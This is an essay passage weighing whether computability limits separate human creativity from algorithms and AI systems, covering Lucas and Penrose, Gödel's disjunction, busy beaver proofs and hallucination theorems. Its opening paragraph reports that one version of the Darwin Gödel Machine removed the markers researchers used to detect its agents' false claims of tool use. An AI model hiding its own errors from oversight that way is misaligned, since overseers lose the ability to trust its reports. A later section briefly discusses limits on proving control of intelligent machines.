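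Some details support Keller. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, and the language model behind the agent did not change. Both systems rely on automatic scoring, which is not available for every problem. When the researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, one version removed the markers the researchers used to detect the false reports.

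Keller could also reply that both systems are still algorithms, so their discoveries are not creative in his sense. The systems do still have blind spots in principle. But if guided searches like these count as algorithmic, the slowness of unguided creativity does not limit them. Keller's argument would then apply only to machines that must work without guidance, and a superintelligence need not be such a machine.

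## Are human minds free of such blind spots?

Keller's claim that people have something algorithms lack rests on his fifth premise, that human beings have no blind spots in principle. In a December 2025 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, he calls this premise the Creativity Hypothesis. It holds that people can break out of any formal or algorithmic scheme, using mental operations that no Turing machine can carry out.

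If the hypothesis is true, human thought has no fixed form. Learning changes the way the mind works instead of filling a ready-made structure, and the part that never changes is "empty or at least very small". People are then proteons, Keller's word for things that no single formal theory describes completely. In an August 2026 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, he contrasts proteons with "formalizable systems", for which one algorithm can compute every property. Scientists can describe part of a proteon exactly and then extend the description, but it always leaves something out, which leads to surprises.

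### Keller's reasons

Keller first appeals to the history of knowledge. If people had the same limits as algorithms, some computable patterns would be permanently out of our reach, yet knowledge keeps growing, new fields branch off and old ones merge. But a fixed program can also produce new results forever, as a program that lists the theorems of arithmetic does. We might also be unaware of our own blind spots. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel considered a person whose mind is a machine that cannot fully understand its own functioning. Gödel said this inability "would then wrongly appear to him as its boundlessness or inexhaustibility".

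Attempts to make the humanities and social sciences exact have failed or worked only in parts, and Keller also takes this as empirical evidence for his hypothesis. But people would be hard to describe exactly even if every brain ran a program, because someone who reads a prediction of their own behaviour can do the opposite. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) quotes Gödel's view that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act so as to negate it.

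Calude and colleagues also prove that a computer cannot always predict its own output ahead of time. If every computation on a universal machine had a shortcut that gave the same output sooner, then even the fastest program for a given output would have a faster one, which is impossible. Some computations therefore have no shortcut, and an observer with the same machine can only find their results by running them. So a system can keep producing surprises even if it follows computable laws.

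The third reason comes from Keller's 2023 essay for Against Professional Philosophy. People prove theorems and write programs, although no general algorithm exists for either task. Keller concludes from this that human abilities go beyond those of algorithms. However, the impossibility theorems rule out only an algorithm that handles *every* case, and nobody has shown that people can handle every case.

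The halting problem is a good example. A program can confirm that many other programs halt by running them. It can also detect many that run forever by recording their complete state after each step, because a program that returns to an earlier state must be in a loop. This simple checker settles infinitely many cases of an undecidable problem. It fails on a program that searches for a whole number whose double is 7, because the number being tested keeps growing and no state recurs. A person can see that this search will never end because 7 is odd. But a programmer can add a test for odd numbers to the checker, and there are other programs for which nobody knows whether they halt.

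Keller describes human progress similarly in a November 2025 essay for Against Professional Philosophy. He says that each time we find another program that always halts, we gain a new "data point" for a function that no program computes. The checker gains data points too, so to surpass all programs, people would have to be able to get every data point correctly.

In June 2026, again for Against Professional Philosophy, Keller wrote that an automatic programmer, "unlike creative humans", could never correct all its gaps and mistakes on its own. He gives no evidence that humans could correct them all. Human programmers leave some problems unsolved and write faulty code for other problems, and Keller himself says that general intelligence cannot avoid error.

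No list of human achievements could decide the question, because any such list is finite and a program could store it as a table. Boyer made a similar point in 1983, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. The philosopher J. R. Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person *could* still do. This is fair, but it means the case for the Creativity Hypothesis needs an argument about human potential, which Lucas thought he had.

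### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. We can write these down as axioms and rules, so everything the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system.
2. If this system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, Gödel's method gives a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". The system cannot prove it.
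3. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula is true.
4. A mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer could add the missing formula to the machine, or even a rule that generates an endless series of such formulas. Lucas replies that this makes a different machine, with a missing formula of its own. He compares the debate to a game in which his opponent, the mechanist, names a machine that is supposed to match the mind, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

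Turing had already discussed this argument in 1950 as the "mathematical objection". He accepted that every machine has such limits, but noted that nobody had proved the human intellect has none. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outdoes one machine on one question has won only a "petty triumph", because another machine could answer it.

Lucas answers that the issue is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. A single difference, however trivial, would show that they are not the same. He is right about this, but he has to be able to carry out step 3 against any machine the mechanist names.

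### Can we know that we are consistent?

Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then the formula is true. The system can usually prove this conditional too. To know that the formula is true, we must also know that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem the system cannot prove that. Putnam raised this difficulty with Lucas in conversation and in a 1960 paper. If we are machines, we cannot prove our own consistency either.

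Lucas replies that people do contradict themselves, but only by mistake, and that we withdraw these mistakes when we notice them. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, whereas people are not prepared to say just anything. He thinks we may assert our own consistency on informal grounds, because we have to assume it to think. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we might have to assume it and still be wrong. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent.

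Koellner uses an example from number theory to show how much Lucas's argument requires. Suppose we add the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was when Koellner wrote. To judge whether *every* system is consistent, people would need a way to settle every statement of the same logical type, which would amount to solving the halting problem. An argument that people surpass machines can't assume this ability from the start.

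Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a program matching the human mind might be too complicated for us to understand, so we might be unable even to construct its Gödel formula. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might well help us write out the formula, but we would still need to know that the system was consistent before we could say the formula was true.

In his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley objects to settling the issue by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His best-known example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas is consistent, he cannot assert it, so it is true. Lucas's defenders have disputed the parallel, and the sentence is not a statement of arithmetic as Gödel's formula is. Still, other people can consistently assert a truth that Lucas cannot, and this doesn't make them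 a different kind of thinker.

### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's work on halting. Suppose a method A takes a program and an input, never makes a mistake, and halts only if it has established that the program runs forever on that input.

We apply A to the question of whether program *n* runs forever on the input *n*, and halt only if A establishes that it does. This procedure is itself a program, so it has a number, say *k*. If program *k* halted on the input *k*, A would have wrongly concluded that it runs forever. Since A is reliable, program *k* runs forever on *k*, and A can never establish this. Anyone who knows that A is reliable can establish it by this argument.

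In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth", where a sound algorithm is one that yields only truths. Mathematicians might still be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, or using one that is not quite sound. A recent defence, Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, lists the assumptions needed to exclude these possibilities. The ideal mathematician must never accept a false statement of the relevant type, or must at least be entitled to trust each proposed system. The essay grants that a mechanist can reject the argument by rejecting such assumptions.

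The 1994 book also contains a new argument, which does not require anyone to identify the algorithm. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". F′ must also be sound, so I can conclude that its Gödel formula is true. But F′ cannot prove that formula, although under the same supposition it captures everything I can conclude. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures all my reasoning.

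The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weak point is the assumption "I know that my reasoning is sound", which he argues leads to a contradiction even if we are not machines. The sentence "I will never believe this sentence" shows how. If I believed it, it would be false. So if I know that all my beliefs are true, I can infer that I will never believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so I now believe it.

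The history of mathematics also gives reason for doubt. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose distinguishes such correctable errors from what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, who brought up Kempe's proof, finds this distinction far too vague.

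Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, calls Penrose's new argument the most sophisticated of its kind. The argument relies on notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability. Koellner sets up a formal system with such notions and shows that the argument fails in it.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems than Lucas and Penrose did. In the 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could settle, or both. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

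Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements that an idealised human mind can prove, and that all of them are true. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the machine does not produce. The mind can never prove this statement, because it proves only what the machine produces, and it can never refute the statement, because it proves only truths.

Gödel believed that the mind does surpass every machine, but he did not think he could prove it. To find out whether anyone could, Koellner adds a symbol for "the idealised mind can prove that…" to formal arithmetic, with a few rules. The mind can prove every truth of pure logic and can draw every inference from what it has proved. Whatever it can prove is true, and it can also prove that it can prove it. These rules are very generous to Lucas's side, since most truths of logic are longer than the number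 of particles in the observable universe. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out what follows from them:

| Statement | Status under these rules |
|---|---|
| Gödel's disjunction | provable |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to be its equal | refutable |
| Some machine is the mind's equal | cannot be refuted |
| The mind knows that some machine is its equal, but not which one | cannot be refuted |

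So the mind may be equivalent to a machine, and may even know that it is, as long as it does not know which machine. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose confused the second row with the third. He concludes that their side needs stronger assumptions or a new framework. The results concern a mind with unlimited time and memory, so proving that such a mind surpasses every machine would not show that any actual person does.

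### What follows if a brain is computable

Nobody has proved that a program could reproduce a person's behaviour. But *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) notes that no mathematical argument against the possibility has gained the general acceptance that the halting problem proof has. If a program could reproduce a person's behaviour, the theorems about unlearnable sequences would apply to people.

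A program that simulated a person could show them their nemesis, a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the person's next guess, one bit at a time on a screen. Chance events in the person's brain could raise their score, but no higher than they would get by tossing a coin. A friend with a different brain might see the pattern at once, but would have a different nemesis.

A real person would die before the sequence got very far. At one bit a second, they would get through about 2.2 billion bits in 70 years. The theorems therefore describe an idealised person who continues forever by the same rules, just as they describe idealised computers.

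Suppose the idealised person's brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, and that its present state and the next bit determine its next state. A finite table can then describe its behaviour, whatever the physics behind it. As the nemesis appears on the screen, the brain must eventually return to an earlier state. From then on, the person's guesses and the bits of the nemesis repeat in a cycle forever, although the cycle could be immensely long.

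By Keller's definition, a person like this would not be generally intelligent, so his argument would not distinguish people from machines. Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, accept that human intelligence is specialised.

### Experiments on human rule learning

In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Peter Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover it, the students proposed other sets of three numbers, were told whether each set fitted, and announced a rule when they felt confident. His rule was that the numbers increase. Only 6 students got it right without first announcing a wrong rule. Of the others, 13 announced one wrong rule, 9 two or more, and 1 never reached a conclusion. Many had tested only examples that fitted their own hypothesis, such as 8, 10, 12.

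People also produce patterns without meaning to. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played a guessing game against visitors. The visitor chose one of two options, and the machine won if it had predicted the choice. It tracked whether the visitor tended to repeat or switch after particular sequences of recent wins and losses. Over 9,795 plays it won 5,218, or 53%. The margin is small, but the probability of doing so well by chance is less than one in a billion.

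In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can consider together by asking them to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on others. For example, the strength of a preference for fresh over frozen cakes might depend on flavour, icing and other features. Accuracy fell sharply from three interacting factors to four, and was no better than chance with five. Keller himself expects any creative mind to have such a limit.

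These are practical failures. Wason's students would have understood his rule immediately if he had told them, and a player who knew how Hagelbarger's machine worked could beat it. An experiment covers only finitely many cases, so it can't establish a blind spot in principle. But the results make it hard to maintain that people find every regularity in practice, or even all the very simple ones.

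### Culture and tools

Writing frees people from much of the limit that Halford and colleagues measured. With a pencil and enough paper and time, a person can carry out any program by hand, and so can compute any computable pattern once given its program. In a May 2026 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, Keller argues that writing, printing, libraries and computers made innovation possible by storing more information, because more program text can describe more complex patterns. This fits Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn every pattern up to a given complexity must be nearly that complex itself.

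Keller also says that each extended algorithm is itself incomplete. The same is true of a whole civilisation if its people and machines are computable. A single program could then reproduce everything they do together, given the same input from the rest of nature, and we could construct a nemesis for that program too. Teachers, notebooks and computers let us learn far more than an isolated brain could, but the larger system each one creates still has blind spots.

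Keller avoids this conclusion by saying that culture has a "creative edge", where people interact directly with social and physical reality in ways no algorithm describes. This claim restates the Creativity Hypothesis, so it cannot support the hypothesis.

### Undecidable questions in physics

Keller's 2023 essay also appeals to physics. He writes that physicists know of systems for which some questions are not computable, and that human beings seem to be such systems. He relies on a theorem from *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, a 2015 paper by Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf.

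The *spectral gap* of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next level up. It affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. Cubitt and colleagues studied flat grids of particles in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours, in the same way everywhere. They showed how to encode any program in the interactions, so that whether the material has a gap depends on whether the program halts. So no algorithm can determine, for every such material, whether it has a gap.

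The theorem concerns grids that grow without limit. For a finite grid, the possible energies come from a finite table of numbers, and a program can always calculate them as precisely as we like in a finite time. That time may be too long to be practical, since 100 particles with two states each already need a table with about 10³⁰ rows.

For any particular finite system of this kind, we could in principle calculate whether it has a gap, although Keller suggests that we generally cannot predict this after adding one atom. No algorithm can always determine whether the behaviour of a growing grid will ever change, which might happen only at some enormous size. A brain is finite, so it never reaches the infinite limit that this result concerns.

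An undecidable question about an object also doesn't show that the object does anything a program could not. A universal machine follows simple rules at every step, yet no formal theory proves all the truths about which programs will run on it forever. The universal machine is a proteon by Keller's definition, so even if people are proteons, they could still be algorithms.

Calude and colleagues trace their examples of uncomputability in physics to the assumption that quantities such as position vary continuously. An exact position then has infinitely many digits, and almost every infinite sequence of digits is uncomputable. They quote Einstein's view that quantum theory counts against this assumption, because a finite number of quantum numbers can completely describe a finite system with finite energy. Even if nature is continuous, a brain would have to read more and more digits of some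 quantity through the noise of warm, wet tissue to exploit this. The digits would almost certainly be random, so the brain could not use them to work out which programs halt.

To support the Creativity Hypothesis, a physical process in the brain would have to supply correct answers that no program can compute. Penrose expects a future theory of physics to be non-computable in a way that matters for thought, and he looks for its effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The vision scientist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to be easy to find there. Penrose expects such physics mainly because of his argument from Gödel's theorem, and Chalmers notes that readers who reject that argument have little reason to accept the physics.

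## Does incompleteness limit useful competence?

If people and machines both have blind spots in principle, this may make little difference to how well either thinks. The impossibility theorems rule out a perfect record, but intelligence doesn't require one. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

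For certain logical systems, no machine can sort all formulas into provable and unprovable ones, so a machine built for this job must sometimes fail to answer. Turing was answering the objection that a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually settle any formula. He asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its designers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of none, and mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, yet we forgive them and let them try again. He added that the theorems do not settle how much intelligence a machine can show if it is not claimed to be infallible.

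### Proving, deciding and doing well

Arguments from incompleteness often run together three goals, which are easy to separate for the halting problem:

| Goal | What it requires | Is it possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving every truth | A formal theory that proves, for every program that runs forever, that it does | No, by Gödel's theorem |
| Deciding every case | A program that answers "halts" or "runs forever" correctly for every program | No, by Turing's theorem |
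| Doing well on most cases | A program that answers correctly for most of the programs it meets | It depends on which programs it meets |

A theory that proved every truth about which programs run forever, and nothing false, would let us decide whether any given program halts. We could run the program while searching for a proof that it runs forever, and eventually either the program would halt or we would find the proof. But an answer can be right without a proof. For any finite collection of programs, some list of answers is correct, and a program that stores this list decides every case in the collection, though finding out which list is correct is the hard part.

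Doing well on a problem is a weaker goal than deciding every case. Consider a tester that runs each program for a million steps, looking for a halt or a loop, and outputs "don't know" if it finds neither. It never makes an error, but it leaves some programs undecided. If we make it output "runs forever" instead of "don't know", it gives a verdict on every program but is wrong about every one that halts after the millionth step.

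No improvement removes all the gaps and errors. There must be infinitely many, because we could correct a finite number by storing the right answers in a table. But infinitely many failures can still be rare. For example, there are infinitely many powers of 10, but only 12 of them lie between 2 and a trillion.

### The busy beaver problem

We can count how many cases are hard by studying small Turing machines. A Turing machine moves along a tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. It is always in one of a fixed number of *states*. Each rule applies to one combination of state and symbol, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine halts when it reaches a combination that has no rule.

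In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with *n* states can run on a blank tape of 0s before it halts. The longest possible run is the *busy beaver number* BB(*n*). Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the obvious way to find it, which is to list all the *n*-state machines, discard those that never halt, and time the rest. Discarding the right ones means solving the halting problem for every machine on the list. Conversely, if we knew BB(*n*), we could tell whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. So no program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*.

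Some individual Busy Beaver values can still be proved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) recounts failed predictions about them. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", but in 1983 Allen Brady published a proof that BB(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this number was BB(5).

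In spring 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state, two-symbol Turing machine that halts when started on a blank tape runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. Most of its contributors were software engineers or students without an academic post. One of them, known only as mxdys, completed the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

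### Settling every five-state machine

A five-state machine has ten places for rules. Each place is either empty or contains one of 20 rules, which gives 21¹⁰ machines, or about 16.7 trillion. The proof avoids most of them. It starts with a machine that has no rules, runs it until it needs one, and then branches into a separate machine for each way of filling the gap. This skips machines that differ only in rules they never use, or only in the names of their states. The remaining 181,385,789 machines went through a series of methods:

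| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Looking for a loop, or for an early halt | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets built from short pieces of tape | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets built from repeated blocks | 6,577 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 |
| Closed sets described by automata | 40 |
| Matching the machine to one already settled | 24 |
| A separate proof for each machine | 13 |

A *closed set* is a collection of situations that contains the starting situation, contains no halting situation, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set never halts. Suppose a program starts at 0, keeps adding 2, and halts if it reaches 7. The even numbers form a closed set, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd. The method can fail on a machine that never halts if the set it uses is too rough and includes a halting situation that the machine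 never reaches. It then returns "unknown" and the next method runs.

The first two methods settled all but 6,837 machines. The 13 that needed separate proofs, about 1 in 14 million of all the machines, were much harder. One of them, Skelet #1, runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

None of this conflicts with Turing's theorem, because the number of five-state machines is finite. As Keller could point out, people kept adding methods from outside whenever the existing ones failed, but the result is an ordinary program that is guaranteed to decide halting correctly for every five-state machine.

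### Six states and more

The same way of listing machines gives about 33 billion with six states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 of them, or about 1 in 25 million, were still undecided on 30 October 2026. Counting equivalent machines only once reduces that to 608. By then, AI systems had helped to settle many of the last thousand or so.

Running the machines step by step is no longer enough, even to identify those that halt. One six-state machine halts after more steps than a tower of powers 2^2^2^…, where the number of 2s is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. To show that it halts, people had to prove rules that cover enormous numbers of steps at once.

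Some of the undecided machines encode hard problems about numbers. The best known is Antihydra, whose behaviour can be described by a simple calculation. The calculation starts with 8. It multiplies each even number by 3/2, and it multiplies each odd number by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. It also keeps a score that starts at 0, adding 2 for each even number and subtracting 1 for each odd one. Antihydra halts if the score ever falls below 0. After the nine numbers above, the score is 12.

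If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the probability P(*n*) of ever falling below 0 from a score of *n* would satisfy

P(*n*) = ½ P(*n* − 1) + ½ P(*n* + 2)

which gives P(*n*) = ((√5 − 1)/2)ⁿ⁺¹, or about 0.618ⁿ⁺¹. Simulations recorded on BusyBeaverWiki have followed the sequence for 2³⁸ steps, by which point the score is above 2³⁷. On this model, the probability that Antihydra will ever halt is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

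This is not a proof, because the numbers follow a fixed rule and are not coin tosses. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine will certainly halt when people have proved it never does. They expect a proof for Antihydra to be very hard, because the calculation resembles the notoriously difficult Collatz problem. Still, even without a guarantee, anyone who bets that Antihydra runs forever is almost certain to be right.

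Larger machines encode more famous problems. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that in September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

For some machines, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove either that the machine halts or that it runs forever. These axioms, called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), are enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. A machine can list every proof from ZF and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

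In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine that ZF cannot settle, which had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists smaller ones, including one with 748 states later that year and one with 432 in August 2025. The record fell four times in October 2026, and Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine has held it since 21 October. Adding the axiom of choice, which mathematicians often use alongside ZF, does not change which machines the axioms can settle.

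The proof for five states uses only methods that ZF allows. So the smallest number of states *n* for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(*n*) is somewhere from 6 to 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is 20 or lower.

A tester that answers "runs forever" for the 215-state machine is right if ZF is consistent, as most mathematicians believe it is. It can give that answer without a proof from ZF. A stronger theory can prove the answer, but then we have to trust that theory.

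### Halting for almost all programs

In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013, first published in 2006), Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that, for one common type of Turing machine, a fast method decides halting for a share of the *n*-state programs that approaches 100% as *n* grows. Even more than the figures for small machines, this result might make hard cases seem always rare.

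Each of these machines starts at the left end of its tape. If it tries to move left from there, it falls off and the computation stops without counting as halted. The method runs an *n*-state program for at most *n* steps and checks whether it falls off or halts before repeating a state.

When a program enters a state for the first time, its earlier steps haven't depended on the rule it will use there, so half of all possible programs move left at that point and half move right. Half of all programs therefore fall off on the first step. When *n* is large, about another eighth fall off on the third step and a sixteenth on the fifth. A walk that moves left or right at random will eventually fall off with probability 1, and a program with many states will rarely repeat one before that happens.

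Nearly all the programs that this method settles therefore crash before they compute anything interesting. If the tape is endless in both directions, there is no edge to fall off, and the proof fails. For such machines Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that a program can decide a smaller share of cases, by picking out programs that contain no instruction to halt. Their share is

(*n* / (*n* + 1))²ⁿ

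which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%. The paper leaves open whether any method can decide a majority.

Hamkins and Miasnikov also give an example from ordinary programming. Most texts that resemble C++ programs contain errors that stop them from running. If we count these texts as programs that do nothing, almost every program does nothing, and halting is easy to decide for almost all of them.

*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem *almost decidable* if a program can recognise and correctly decide a set of cases whose share approaches 100%. Any undecidable problem can be given this property by renumbering its cases. For example, the numbers 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can represent the original cases, and every other number a case where the answer is obviously "no". A program that handles only the obvious cases then succeeds on almost every number, although it solves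 none of the original cases. A success rate is informative only if the cases resemble those that someone needs to solve. The no-free-lunch average fails as a guide to real learning for the same reason.

### When worst cases matter

People intend most programs to stop, and for most purposes they can tolerate a halting tester that occasionally fails. But failures may not be rare if an adversary chooses the programs it tests.

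Suppose a tester always answers whether a given program halts. Since a program can obtain its own text, an adversary can write one that runs the tester on that text and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester's answer is wrong. This program is only slightly longer than the tester and needs little more time to defeat it. A tester that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid the error, but then it doesn't determine whether this program halts. Malware writers can exploit a virus scanner in a similar way, by changing their program until their own copy of the scanner lets it through.

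Rare failures also matter when we need certainty. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) calls certainty that a machine will do what people want "a tremendously high bar", because it requires a mathematical proof from exact descriptions of the machine and the desired behaviour. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general method can ensure control over intelligent machines, because such a method would also solve the halting problem.

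Fox disputes how far this argument extends. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. He finds that the theorem does not apply to every trait of a machine, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is safe or moral.

The impossibility applies to a method that must handle every possible machine, but engineers can restrict themselves to machines whose behaviour they can prove. The busy beaver collaboration did this with its own software, proving in Coq that its programs for testing whether machines halt never give a wrong answer. This doesn't conflict with Turing's theorem because the programs are allowed to return "unknown".

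### Automatic programmers and human ones

Keller's June 2026 essay for Against Professional Philosophy applies the limits to AI systems that write software. A system guaranteed to return only correct programs must leave some specifications unanswered, while one guaranteed to return a program every time must return some wrong ones. Turing described the same tradeoff in 1947.

The claim holds in general, and the proof needs only simple specifications of the form "print 1 if Turing machine M halts on a blank tape, and print 0 if it runs forever". For any M, either "print 1" or "print 0" is a correct program. But an automatic programmer that always chose the right one would solve the halting problem, so every automatic programmer must fail on some of these specifications, even though each has a one-line solution.

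A human programmer given the same specification, with Antihydra as M, can decline the job or return "print 0" and very probably be right. An automatic programmer can do the same. Keller contrasts such systems with "creative humans", which assumes that people have no blind spots in principle. The arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail to establish this. Fox argues from quantum mechanics that physical systems can compute only what Turing machines can. If so, even people with unlimited time and the best possible instruments could not satisfy every specification of this kind.

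Keller also expects a system to close its gaps on its own, which people do not do. Turing observed in 1947 that mathematicians train for a long time and that no individual adds very much to what is already known. He thought a machine should likewise be allowed contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards.

Keller accepts that someone could correct each gap or mistake in an automatic programmer. It follows that, for every specification with a correct program, some algorithm can produce one. His theorem also sets no minimum error rate. It is consistent with a system that fails on one task in a billion and with one that fails on every second task.

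Developers can also choose how a system fails. They can require a proof with every program and have a simple checker reject any program whose proof is faulty. The system will then return no program for some specifications, but it will not return one that violates its specification. The specification may still be wrong if the customer asked for the wrong thing.

Most faults in everyday software have ordinary, practical causes, such as a misread requirement or a case that nobody tested. Both people and machines can reduce these faults. To find out which makes fewer, we would have to give both the same tasks and count the faults.

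## Do these limits show up in the AI systems we have?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. They sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call *hallucinations*. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) applied the diagonal argument to these errors and concluded that no language model can avoid them all. If they are right, errors that users see every day are explained by a theorem that applies to all algorithms.

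### A diagonal argument about false answers

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a program that halts with an output for every input, regardless of how it works inside. They assume a *ground truth*, a function f that gives the one correct output for each input. The model trains on inputs paired with their correct outputs, and each example may change it, so training produces an endless series of versions. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every version gets at least one input wrong.

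The proof builds f one question at a time, much as Putnam built a sequence to defeat a predictor:

1. Ask the untrained model the first question, and let the correct answer be anything except its output.
2. Train the model on that question and answer. Ask both versions the second question, and choose a correct answer that neither gave.
3. Train the model on the second pair as well, ask all three versions the third question, choose an answer that none of them gave, and continue in this way.

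After ten examples, the model is wrong about the eleventh question and every later one, and the same pattern holds for any other number of examples. The steps that construct f are a program, so f is computable. The construction also works against a whole family of models at once if one program can list them.

The theorem is correct, but the argument for applying it to real chatbots is weak. Xu and colleagues reason that their formal world is part of the real world, so real models must hallucinate too. The proof shows only that each model fails in *some* possible world, where the right answers depend on the model's outputs. Real facts would cause this kind of failure only by accident, as would the natural processes a predictor is applied to.

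The definition of hallucination is also broad. It allows only one correct output for each input, so a good paraphrase counts as an error. Xu and colleagues accept that a model does not hallucinate if it never answers, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. They also say that their theorem for individual models does not apply to a model that consults a database or uses a calculator, because it gets information about f from a source other than examples.

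They name some tasks that present models must fail, such as writing out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, or more than a quadrillion when *n* is 50, and a model whose computing time grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ cannot print them all. A person could not finish the list either, but that would not mean the person believed something false.

### How rare can the errors be?

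Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply by asking how often a user would meet one of these errors. They allow each question to have several acceptable answers, and they begin by strengthening the negative result. Under some single ground truth, every language model is wrong on infinitely many questions. No program can answer every question acceptably under that ground truth, since such a program would itself be a language model without errors.

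A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a user a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the model answers the first 20 questions correctly and every later one incorrectly, this user will get a wrong answer less than once per million questions on average.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a program can make the probability of an error as small as we like by memorising every training example and returning an empty text for any other question. This holds whichever answers count as acceptable and however often each question comes up, provided there are enough examples, all with acceptable answers and from the same source as the later questions. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the program has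 already seen almost every question it is likely to be asked.

Nobody could use this method, because the proof may require examples of nearly all strings of 50 symbols, and an alphabet of 27 symbols gives more than 10⁷¹ of them. Suzuki and colleagues show that in the worst case no other method needs much less data. A learner can only memorise if the answer to one question gives no information about the next, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Practical systems need far less data because real questions and answers have patterns.

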